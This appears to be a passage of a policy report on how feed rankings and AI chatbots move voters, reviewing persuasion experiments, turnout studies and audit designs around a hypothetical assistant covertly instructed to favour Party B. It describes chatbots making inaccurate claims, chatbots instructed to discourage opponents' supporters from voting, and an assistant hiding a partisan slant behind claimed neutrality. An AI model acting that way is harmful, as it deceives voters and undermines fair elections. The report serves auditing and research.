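In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 17,095 people installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Only 53% of this smaller group answered at least one of the two later surveys, so the result on polarization uses before-and-after answers from about 5,000 people. The response rate was almost identical in the treatment and control groups, and people with similar backgrounds were equally likely to respond in both. The analysis also compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones, so that a change in who responded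 would not look like a change in attitudes. But checks like these cannot measure the reactions of people who left because they disliked the new feed.

In the X experiment, 22.7% of participants who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues used a method called Lee bounds to test whether this difference could explain their findings. The method removes enough people from the group with fewer dropouts to make the rates equal. It does this twice, once removing those with the highest scores and once those with the lowest, to get a highest and a lowest estimate of the effect. The team concluded that dropouts did not explain their findings.

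An auditor looking for partisan advantage should run these checks separately for A's and B's supporters. Even if dropout is equal overall, one group could have lost wavering A supporters and the other loyal A supporters.

### People on phones

Stray and colleagues' extension worked only in Chrome on a computer. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop or laptop, and they still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. The extension recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes of active use a day across the three platforms. A rule that also applied to phones would reach people for longer each day, so the experiment probably understates the effect such a rule would have on these participants.

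The effect on people who use only their phones is harder to predict, since they may differ in age, income or politics. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Weighting the answers can correct for the number of people from each party, but Republicans who browse on a laptop may still react differently from those who don't. If A's supporters mostly use phones, a desktop test might miss the people whose votes are in dispute. Switching between feeds has the advantage that users can also do it on a phone, though researchers then have to rely largely on participants to say whether they kept to the setting.

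### People outside the experiment

A small experiment changes the feeds of only a few thousand people. When a company changes everyone's feed, people also see different posts because other users behave differently.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a simple news-ranking system to study this. Readers click on an article and may then highlight it, much as they might like or share a post. Each click adds to the article's popularity, and more popular articles appear higher in the list that later readers see:

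- For readers in the same political group (left, centre or right), a click adds 1 point, or 1 + η points if the reader also highlights the article.
- For readers in the other groups, the same action adds 1 − λ times as much.

Here η is the reward for active engagement and λ is the degree of personalization. If η is 100, one reader who highlights an article raises it as much as 101 readers who only click. People with more extreme views highlight more often, so the articles they like rise in the ranking and moderate readers see those articles more. If λ is 1, each group's list ignores what the other groups do. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested the system with hundreds of people and found that combining a strong engagement reward with strong personalization led to more extreme and more polarized reading than a ranking with neither. They did not measure what people came to believe.

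The same process could make a platform-wide change have different effects from a test of it. In a test, participants' clicks barely affect the scores that determine what everyone else sees. After a full launch, millions of people would no longer see the insults or reply to them, so the insults would become less popular as well as being ranked lower. Journalists and politicians might also change how they write. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to reduce polarization further.

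That expectation doesn't extend to the balance between parties. If B's politicians learned the favoured style faster than A's, B would gain more from the full launch than anyone would have predicted from a small experiment. If A's learned faster, A might end up ahead. The invented company could measure part of this by introducing the new ranking first in randomly chosen regions and comparing voting intentions between whole regions instead of individual users, though posts that cross regional borders would blur the comparison. Outsiders can't run such a test, so a regulator who wants one has to ask for it before the company changes the feed for everybody.

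## Estimating how far conversations with AI move voters

A chatbot's effect on opinion is easier to isolate than a feed's, because researchers can give two voters different conversations without changing what anyone else reads. Most of their experiments so far have tested chatbots instructed to persuade. The hypothetical election assistant is supposed to inform, so its operator and critics need to know how much of this evidence applies to it.

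### The standard experiment

Participants first rate a candidate or a policy, usually from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each of them to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, a chatbot argues for a set position. In the control group, participants either talk with the chatbot about something unrelated to politics or have no conversation. Everyone then answers the same questions again, and some researchers ask them a third time weeks later.

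Suppose average support for a rent cap starts at 40 in both groups. It rises to 49 after a persuasive conversation and to 41 in the control group, which talked about gardening. The effect is the 9-point rise minus the control group's 1-point rise, or 8 points. This is an average, so everyone might have moved 8 points, or one person in ten might have moved 80 and the rest not at all.

The estimated effect also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. A chatbot arguing for B will seem most persuasive when compared with one arguing for A, less persuasive when compared with a neutral conversation, and least persuasive when compared with a campaign advertisement for B, which also persuades some people.

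### Three national elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments, run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for one of the two leading candidates, be respectful and stick to facts. The table compares participants whose chatbots argued for opposing candidates.

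| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in intention to vote for each candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These gaps combine the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions, so one chatbot's effect compared with no conversation is probably about half as large. In Canada, for example, the share intending to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points among people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot. David Rand, a senior author, said that "roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland switched", according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). That figure is close to the gap between the two chatbots, so an operator running only one should expect a smaller effect.

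The US effect was smaller but still large for politics. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew a lot about both candidates. This is consistent with an experiment on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among voters without strong views on it, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to one arguing for "no". That group had only 193 people, so the exact figure is uncertain. But Anthropic also found that people were especially likely to want voting advice from its chatbot on ballot measures.

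The US chatbots also had instructions to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. The encouragement raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by more than two points on a 100-point scale, but the discouragement had no detectable effect.

More than a month later, Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again. People who had moved 10 points during the conversation were, on average, still about 3.4 points from where they had started. Some of them might have changed their minds without the conversation, though the researchers think this unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two measurements. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly avoids this problem, but that comparison no longer showed a clear difference in candidate preference. In an exploratory analysis, people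 who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris. The researchers found no equivalent lasting effect for the pro-Trump chatbot.

### Less accurate arguments for the right

Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In the US experiment, a model from the company Perplexity rated the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100. The researchers' estimates imply that the pro-Trump chatbot's first message scored about 35 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's, and that the gap shrank to about 9 points by the last message.

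*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, suggests that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". If so, two parties could use the same chatbot with the same instruction to be truthful, and one party's voters would still receive worse information.

The judge's own slant is another possible cause. Lin and colleagues checked Perplexity's model on 207 news articles and found that its ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.79, higher than the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. But campaign arguments are harder to rate than news. The model gave 0 out of 100 to a message praising Trump's integrity and to another praising Harris's transparency, partly for bias in both cases. The scores therefore measure one-sidedness as well as falsehood, and an auditor would do better to check individual claims.

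### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6 for a 200-word message by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. An earlier paper, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no clear advantage for interactive or personalised messages over a generic one.

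The researchers then varied one feature at a time:

- **Size.** Using ten times as much computing power to train a model went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o of similar size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best, and to send that one. This made a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as GPT-4o.
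- **Instructions.** Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less well.
- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the person added only about 0.4 points.

Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each checkable claim in a conversation, while accuracy tended to fall. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A chatbot combining the most persuasive options would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of such a chatbot's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

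The persuasive effect doesn't seem to depend on false claims, however. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. An operator might therefore be able to remove many of the errors and keep most of the persuasive effect, which would make the chatbot more accurate without making it less of a threat to Party A.

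### AI against expert persuaders

The 2025 experiments didn't show whether AI could do better than a skilled campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in text conversations about ten UK policies. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to do research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

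| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't clearly make them more persuasive. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

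Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. An operator therefore can't rely on users to complain about inaccurate answers, and an auditor can infer very little from a lack of complaints.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation in spring would therefore have little effect on an autumn election. One in the final week could have a much larger effect, and nobody yet knows what dozens of conversations over a year would do.

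### From opinions to actions

People can change their answer on a survey without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that measured action. Chatbots asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

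The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few combinations and strategies, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for producing signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

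Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. An election can likewise be influenced by winning over opponents or by getting supporters to the polls. An auditor who checks only whether the invented assistant changes minds could miss its influence if it changed nobody's mind but reminded only B's supporters to vote.

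AI can also persuade people to donate money. In the contest with human experts, a chatbot and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the chatbot raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. Signing a petition or making a small donation takes little effort or money, and none of these experiments measured whether anyone voted differently.

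### Comparing companies' models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage or lower college tuition fees for illegal immigrants. Chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven exchanges, so people also spent more time with the chatbots.

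In a second experiment, in November 2025, each model received either a plain instruction to persuade or an instruction to use facts, the approach that had worked best in the earlier UK research. The table shows how many percentage points each model moved support in the direction it argued for.

| Model | Overall | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
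| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The margins of error are wide, and the difference between Claude and Grok is more certain than the order of the two models that fall between them. But the drop for GPT-5 is a problem for the theory that chatbots persuade people with facts. Chen and colleagues also found that conversations with more sources and numbers weren't detectably more persuasive, while those that suggested concrete actions were. Lin and colleagues found that forbidding the chatbots to use facts cut the gap between them from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and to 2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues reply that such a ban might make a model worse at conversation in general. The amount of information probably matters, but an auditor shouldn't assume that one instruction will affect every model the same way.

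All the models were also more persuasive when arguing for the liberal side. Each participant heard the case against their own view, so the models may have argued the liberal side better, or the conservatives who signed up for the experiment may have been easier to persuade.

### Assistants with no instruction to persuade

When a voter asks an ordinary assistant about housing, nobody has told the assistant to favor a side. It may still mention B's successes more often than A's because of its training or the web pages it finds. In their 2026 paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues write that such conversations can shift political views, and they cite two studies as evidence. *Hidden persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) examines the political leanings of models that companies have since replaced, so it is now of historical interest. *How AI chatbots shape political attitudes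 when they are not prompted to persuade* (Yousefi and Madsen, 2026) is recent.

Early evidence on writing assistants is more reassuring. In a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, an AI assistant left people's policy positions unchanged. But people could ignore its suggestions and it had no political slant, so the study shows only that AI help with writing doesn't have to change opinions. The more recent experiments by Röttger and colleagues show that it can, even when nobody has asked the AI to be more persuasive.

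We can roughly estimate the effect of a slanted answer from the persuasion experiments. Suppose the invented assistant gives a voter six claims that help B and four that help A. If opposing claims cancel out and each remaining claim moves the voter 0.3 points, the conversation moves the voter 0.6 points towards B. A chatbot built to persuade might move the same voter 10 points or more. The estimate could be too high, because an assistant doesn't choose its claims for their persuasive force, or too low, because people may be less guarded with a tool they use every day and may use it many times before an election.

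People seem to resist a slant they know about. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't been shown to reduce its effect. Voters would therefore gain more from learning that the invented assistant has instructions to favour B than from learning that it is a machine.

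An auditor can measure the slant's effect by randomly assigning voters to three groups. The first would discuss politics with the assistant as it is, the second would do so with the instruction to favour B removed, and the third would discuss something other than politics. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the slant. The difference between the second and third is the effect of discussing politics with the assistant without the slant, which might include some useful learning. If the effect is below one point, the test would need thousands of people in each group.

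### The sceptical case

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that commentators have overestimated AI's influence on elections, because the large effects people predicted for 2024 didn't happen. This is a fair criticism of those predictions, but it is weaker evidence about later models, and an effect of a point or two would be hard to see in an election result.

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, gives several reasons to expect small effects. Researchers paid people to talk to the chatbots, but outside a survey, a campaign has to compete for attention, and people avoid or discount sources they distrust. Deeply held political views are also hard to change. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear many conflicting messages and often choose whether to engage with a persuasive AI.

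The 2026 experiments resolve some of these questions. AI was more persuasive than campaign videos, canvassers and champion debaters. Its effects went beyond survey answers, since people also signed petitions and gave away money. Participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, which might have put them on guard or led them to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects don't depend on that knowledge, because AI was also persuasive in the contest with human experts, where participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. An effect that is still detectable months later is also hard to explain as politeness to researchers.

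The evidence is mixed on how durable opinions are. AI won over 48% of the people who initially opposed its position, compared with 24% to 34% for the human persuaders. But about six-sevenths of the average effect had disappeared by the follow-up.

It remains unclear how many voters would give an AI their attention outside an experiment. All of these experiments paid their participants, and the conversations with the expert persuaders and their AI rivals typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign that long. People also told Jungherr and Rauchfleisch that AI outreach would make them want to avoid such campaigns in future. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. They also cite reports that campaigns already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, which suggests that some voters will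 take part.

The other large gap is the absence of rival messages. Participants heard from one persuader at a time, while a voter in a real campaign might hear from B's chatbot on Monday and A's on Tuesday. If the two are equally persuasive, much of the effect should cancel out. This part of the sceptical case is strongest for open campaigning, where each party can answer the other, and weaker for a popular assistant that voters choose to consult. Such an assistant already has their attention, and if its slant towards B is hidden, A doesn't know there is anything to answer.

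### Accurate facts for one side

If the operator removes every false claim and the assistant still moves voters to B, the operator could say that it has only told people the truth. This defence has some force, because a voter who learns that B built 40,000 homes knows something relevant. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that AI persuasion might leave citizens better informed than the selective or misleading advocacy it replaces.

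But the election experiments show why accuracy isn't enough. Lin and colleagues gave opposing chatbots the same instruction to rely on facts, and Canadians ended up about 10 points apart depending on which one they talked to. That experiment assigned the side at random. In the invented case, the facts persuaded voters, but they all moved towards B because the operator chose that side. Truthful answers could have moved the same voters towards A if the operator had preferred A.

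One-sided argument is normal in a courtroom, where each side has a lawyer and the judge works for neither. Party B's labelled chatbot resembles one of the lawyers, but the assistant claims to be neutral, so a voter has no reason to look for the other side's case. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 experiments, Lisa Argyle stresses that democratic persuasion works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. An assistant could meet that condition, and let the voter decide which arguments to hear, by arguing for either party on request or by giving the best case for each.

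The company that supplies the model has a similar power over everyone who uses it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both parties had equal access to the best systems, suppliers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. There is little sign of such limits in the experiments so far. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model is recorded as declining to take its assigned side in only one conversation. A supplier could introduce limits in its next update, and a party that depended on the model would have little time to find another.

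## Converting a shift in opinion into votes and seats

A new ranking rule or a model update can decide an election only if enough voters encounter it, change their vote because of it and still feel the same way on polling day. Multiplying these quantities gives its effect on the result:

change in margin = voters × share exposed × share who switch × share of the effect that lasts × 2

The share who switch is a net figure, equal to the share who move from A to B minus the share who move from B to A. The factor of 2 is needed because each person who switches takes a vote from A and gives one to B.

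Suppose that 5 million people vote in the invented country, and that under the old ranking A would have won by 0.5 points, or 25,000 votes. The platform reaches 40% of voters, or 2 million people, and 1% of them switch from A to B. If the whole effect lasts until the election, 20,000 people switch and the margin moves by 40,000 votes, or 0.8 points, so B wins by 15,000. If only a third of the effect lasts, the margin moves by about 13,300 votes, or 0.27 points, and A still wins. The result changes only if more than 62.5% of the effect lasts.

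The 1% is a share of everyone exposed. If half of those people supported A to begin with, A lost 2% of its supporters on the platform and will probably quote that figure. Results on opinion scales can't be used directly in the formula, because only people who were already close to undecided switch their vote. Someone who rates A 40 points above B and moves 3 points towards B still votes for A.

The figure of 1% is conjecture for a feed, because neither of the large feed experiments on X and other platforms measured votes. There is some evidence for chatbots from the 2024 US experiment, where opposing chatbots left voting intentions 2 to 3 points apart, so one alone may have moved a little over 1%. The figure of a third also roughly matches the share of individual shifts that remained after a month in that experiment, though much less of the effect survived in the later contest with expert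 persuaders.

### Turnout and seats

Bringing someone to the polls moves the margin by one vote, half as much as switching a voter from one candidate to the other. If the platform had brought out 20,000 extra supporters of B and changed nobody's mind, A would still have won by 5,000. Keeping 20,000 of A's supporters at home would have had the same effect. A calmer feed might unintentionally keep some voters at home, since people who become less enthusiastic about their own party may not vote, even if they never consider the other one.

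How votes become seats depends on the electoral system. Suppose the country has 100 districts of 50,000 voters each, and A would have won 52 of them. If the 20,000 switchers are spread evenly, each district has 200 of them, which moves its margin by 400 votes. A then loses only the districts it would have won by fewer than 400 votes. Three such districts would give B a majority, with 51 seats. If there were none, the switchers wouldn't change any seats. Under proportional representation, B's share of the vote would rise by 0.4 points, worth at most one seat in 100.

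In practice, voters who switch wouldn't be spread evenly, because a platform's users cluster by age and region. A few hundred can change the outcome where the race is close. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 269 of his voters switching to Al Gore would have reversed the result.

### How many voters use AI for election information

According to Princeton researchers who tested ChatGPT's memory, between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the survey question is asked. The lower estimate is from the Pew Research Center, and the higher one is from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

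Survey estimates of how many adults use chatbots for election or political information range from 8% to about 44%, and differences in question wording probably explain much of that range. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed in mid-October said they were using chatbots for information related to that year's elections. This leaves out people who intended to ask a chatbot in the final days. A September AP-NORC poll included plans as well as past use and found 21% for learning about a candidate or ballot issue, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Verasight's March 2026 survey, *Views on AI in elections*, asked about politics in general. About 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who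 did so at least occasionally.

The share of people who use chatbots for election information also depends on the population measured. Pew's 8% of US adults is equivalent to 15% of chatbot users, because only about half of adults use chatbots (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). The same article gives 11% for adults under 50 and 4% for older adults. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so the share among people who vote may be below 8%.

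The formula depends most on voters who might switch, and they seem harder to reach with chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll of 1,892 registered voters. Of those who had chosen a party for Congress, 15% to 17% expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 9% of undecided voters.

However, people also encounter AI without looking for it. The Princeton researchers cite a finding that 65% of Americans at least sometimes see AI-generated summaries in search results, and in the May poll 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Nobody has established how many searches about candidates produce a summary, so neither percentage can be used as the share of voters exposed.

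*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an analysis of conversation logs by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler, in which 5% to 18% of queries to Grok and ChatGPT were political. These are shares of queries rather than users, and a few frequent users could account for many of the political ones. Most of the political queries were requests for facts, though a slant can influence people through factual answers too, as the housing example showed.

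The table shows what reach does to the invented election if 1% of exposed voters switch. A's lead without the influence is 0.5 points.

| Share of voters exposed | Shift in margin if all of the effect lasts | If a third lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.16 points | 0.05 points |
| 21% | 0.42 points | 0.14 points |
| 40% | 0.80 points | 0.27 points |

Only one of the six combinations puts B in office. These percentages also cover all chatbots combined, but a slant in one company's product reaches only that company's users.

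### The Facebook turnout experiments

The best evidence on real votes comes from Facebook's reminders to vote, which it showed to its American users. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) recounts the 2010 experiment and reports a repeat in 2012. Both experiments compared Facebook accounts with public voting records, so they measured whether people voted rather than whether they said they did in a survey.

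Facebook's 2010 experiment with a get-out-the-vote message covered 61 million users, about 6 million of whom the researchers could match to a voting record. They estimated that the message led 340,000 more people to vote, 60,000 of them directly and 280,000 through close friends who saw it. In The New Republic, Zittrain mistakenly adds the 60,000 to the 340,000.

In 2012 Facebook assigned 96% of users to receive both a banner about the election and stories about friends who had voted, and 1% to receive neither. Among 15 million people with matching records in 13 states, the combination raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points. Each close friend who got the banner raised a person's chance of voting by a further 0.10 points. People had about five close friends each, so there were roughly two extra votes through friends for every direct one, and 270,000 extra votes in all. The total includes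 no effect on people whose records couldn't be matched, so it may be too low.

Facebook chose the recipients at random, so the experiments weren't designed to favour a party. Zittrain warned that a company could instead remind only one side's supporters to vote, identifying them from the pages they have "liked". He points out that the people with most cause for complaint would be those who got no reminder, and they might never know that others had. His scenario is a thought experiment, and he offers no evidence that any platform has done this.

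The 2012 results suggest roughly how much selective reminders could achieve. Suppose the invented platform sends reminders to 1 million supporters of B and to nobody else. If the reminders raise turnout by 0.24 points, 2,400 more of them vote. If their friends add another 4,800 votes, all for B, the total is 7,200, or 0.14 points. That is well short of A's 25,000-vote lead, though it is 13 times Bush's margin in Florida. This total is close to an upper limit for one round of reminders of this strength, because some of those friends would support A.

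### Effects too small for an ordinary study

If an auditor randomly assigns people to the new feed or the old one and later asks how they voted, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is B's share of the vote and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. With p at 50% and d at one percentage point, this gives the 39,000 people per group mentioned earlier. Because the formula squares d, halving the difference quadruples the number of people.

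| Rise in B's vote share among people exposed | Shift in national margin at 40% reach | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.8 points | 39,000 |
| 0.625 points | 0.5 points | 100,000 |
| 0.5 points | 0.4 points | 157,000 |
| 0.33 points | 0.27 points | 353,000 |

An effect of 0.625 points would tie the hypothetical election, so a study designed to detect any decisive effect would need at least 100,000 people in each group. Surveying people both before and after could cut that to about 19,000 per group, which is still far more than most researchers can recruit.

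Even Facebook's experiment nearly failed to detect an effect on turnout. Turnout in 2012 was 74.08% among people assigned to both treatments and 73.91% among those assigned to neither. The plausible range for the difference ran from −0.05 to +0.40 percentage points, so Jones and colleagues couldn't tell it from zero. They detected the effect only after accounting for whether each person had voted in 2010. Although the large group had 14 million people, the estimate was imprecise because the comparison group had only 150,139. Many people in the comparison group also had friends who got the banner, so comparing the two groups directly would have missed the votes that came through friends.

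A study with 2,000 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 4.4 points in a party's support. If the feed reaches 40% of voters, a difference that size would move the national margin by 3.5 points. So if the study finds no effect, the feed could still decide a close race, though the result doesn't support Party A's complaint. It would be useful to publish the largest shift the study can't rule out, converted into votes and compared with the expected margin.

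### Search rankings and their critics

The psychologist Robert Epstein (not the Epstein who studied values in X's feed) has made much larger claims about platforms. In 2015 he and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about candidates on a mock search engine that ranked pages favouring one candidate first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, often without the voters noticing.

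That 20% is a relative increase in support for the favoured candidate. If 50 of 100 undecided voters leaned towards B before searching and 60 did afterwards, the shift is 20%, although only ten people switched. If a tenth of the electorate is undecided, those ten in 100 are 1% of all voters, and their switch changes the margin by 2 points. This assumes that every undecided voter uses the same biased search engine and that the effect lasts in full. If a quarter of them use it and a third of the effect lasts, the margin changes by 0.17 points.

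Google replied that it had never re-ranked results to manipulate users. Critics doubt that the laboratory result would hold in a real campaign. Most of the American participants chose between Australian politicians they knew little about, with one search engine as their only source, whereas voters in a national election have heard about the candidates for months.

Epstein's later work shows how far results from a simulation can differ from those in the field. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2026) showed 534 people an imitation of Facebook with 30 posts about special elections. Half of them also saw three reminders to vote, one of which used their name and mentioned a recent natural disaster in their state. Intentions to vote rose by more than 40% under some conditions, whereas Facebook's real reminders raised turnout by a fraction of a percentage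 point. The comparison isn't exact, since a special election leaves more people to mobilise than a presidential one, but intentions are also much easier to change than behaviour. Epstein and colleagues accept that intentions and votes can differ, and that simulations can't establish whether any company uses such methods. Their numbers should therefore be used in the formula only as a guess about the worst case.

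### After several elections

The calculations so far treat each election as a separate event, but parties, candidates and donors plan ahead. There is hardly any direct evidence on how they would respond to a platform that favoured the same side for years, so most of what follows is conjecture.

Suppose the margin in an evenly matched district is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction (one standard deviation). A lasting tilt of 0.8 points towards B lowers A's chance of winning from 50% to about 42%. A talented person deciding whether to give up a job and stand for A might notice that difference, and so might donors who back likely winners. If weaker candidates and less money then move the margin another 0.8 points towards B, A's chance falls to 34%, although the platform's own effect hasn't grown. In a district where A already expects to lose by 10 points, the tilt makes almost no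 difference to anyone's plans.

Parties would probably also adjust what they promise. If the feed moves angry posts down and A's main issue makes people angry, as crime does, A could soften its language or talk about something else. It might also adopt one of B's popular policies to win back votes. Elections could then become close again, and an auditor looking only at results would see no tilt, even though voters had a narrower choice of policies than before.

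Some of the necessary behaviour already exists. In 2026, ChatGPT cited websites posing as local newspapers, which suggests that people promoting candidates already produce material for AI systems to find. Users of X kept following activists the platform's algorithm had introduced them to, so a feed's influence can outlast the ranking that caused it. Neither finding shows that a tilt changes who stands for office or what parties promise.

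Epstein and colleagues argue that rivals can't counteract a platform's own messages the way they can answer a billboard with another billboard. This claim is too strong for a tilt that everyone knows about, since a party can campaign elsewhere or complain publicly. It is more plausible if the tilt is hidden, because A might then blame its candidates for losses the feed caused and replace people who were doing well. Testing this would take records of who stood, who donated and what each party promised over several elections, ideally from regions that received the new ranking at different times.

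## Checking the claim that the outcome was good

Suppose the new ranking did move enough votes to put B in office, and the company says the country is better off. To support that claim, it should provide a measure of success fixed before the results came in, a comparison with the next best policy, an account of who lost, and evidence that the gain lasts.

A company with plenty of data can usually find something that improved. If it checks 20 unrelated outcomes of a change that does nothing, using the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will seem to have improved is about 40%. Stray and colleagues guarded against this by publicly listing their ten main outcomes in advance. Only polarization, users' experiences and the time people spent on the platforms detectably changed. Support for partisan violence and empathy with the other side, the two outcomes closest to polarization, did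 not. A company free to choose its outcomes afterwards could have reported only the fall in polarization.

The best alternative to the company's re-ranking may not be the old feed. In the same experiment, adding posts from reliable news outlets reduced polarization about as much as promoting constructive posts and demoting insults, without penalising anyone for their tone. But users reported worse experiences with the added news and no detectable change with the re-ranking, so the comparison might still favour the company's policy. The company would still have to find out which policy changed fewer votes.

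It is harder to tell whether the gain lasts. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined results for 77 treatments and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. Repeating the treatments didn't help much. But most of them were one-off exercises, whereas a feed affects its users every day. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so a six-month experiment probably captured an effect that would continue. That is reasonable, but if the benefit continues only while the ranking stays in place, the country depends on the company to maintain it.

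### Does less hostility strengthen democracy?

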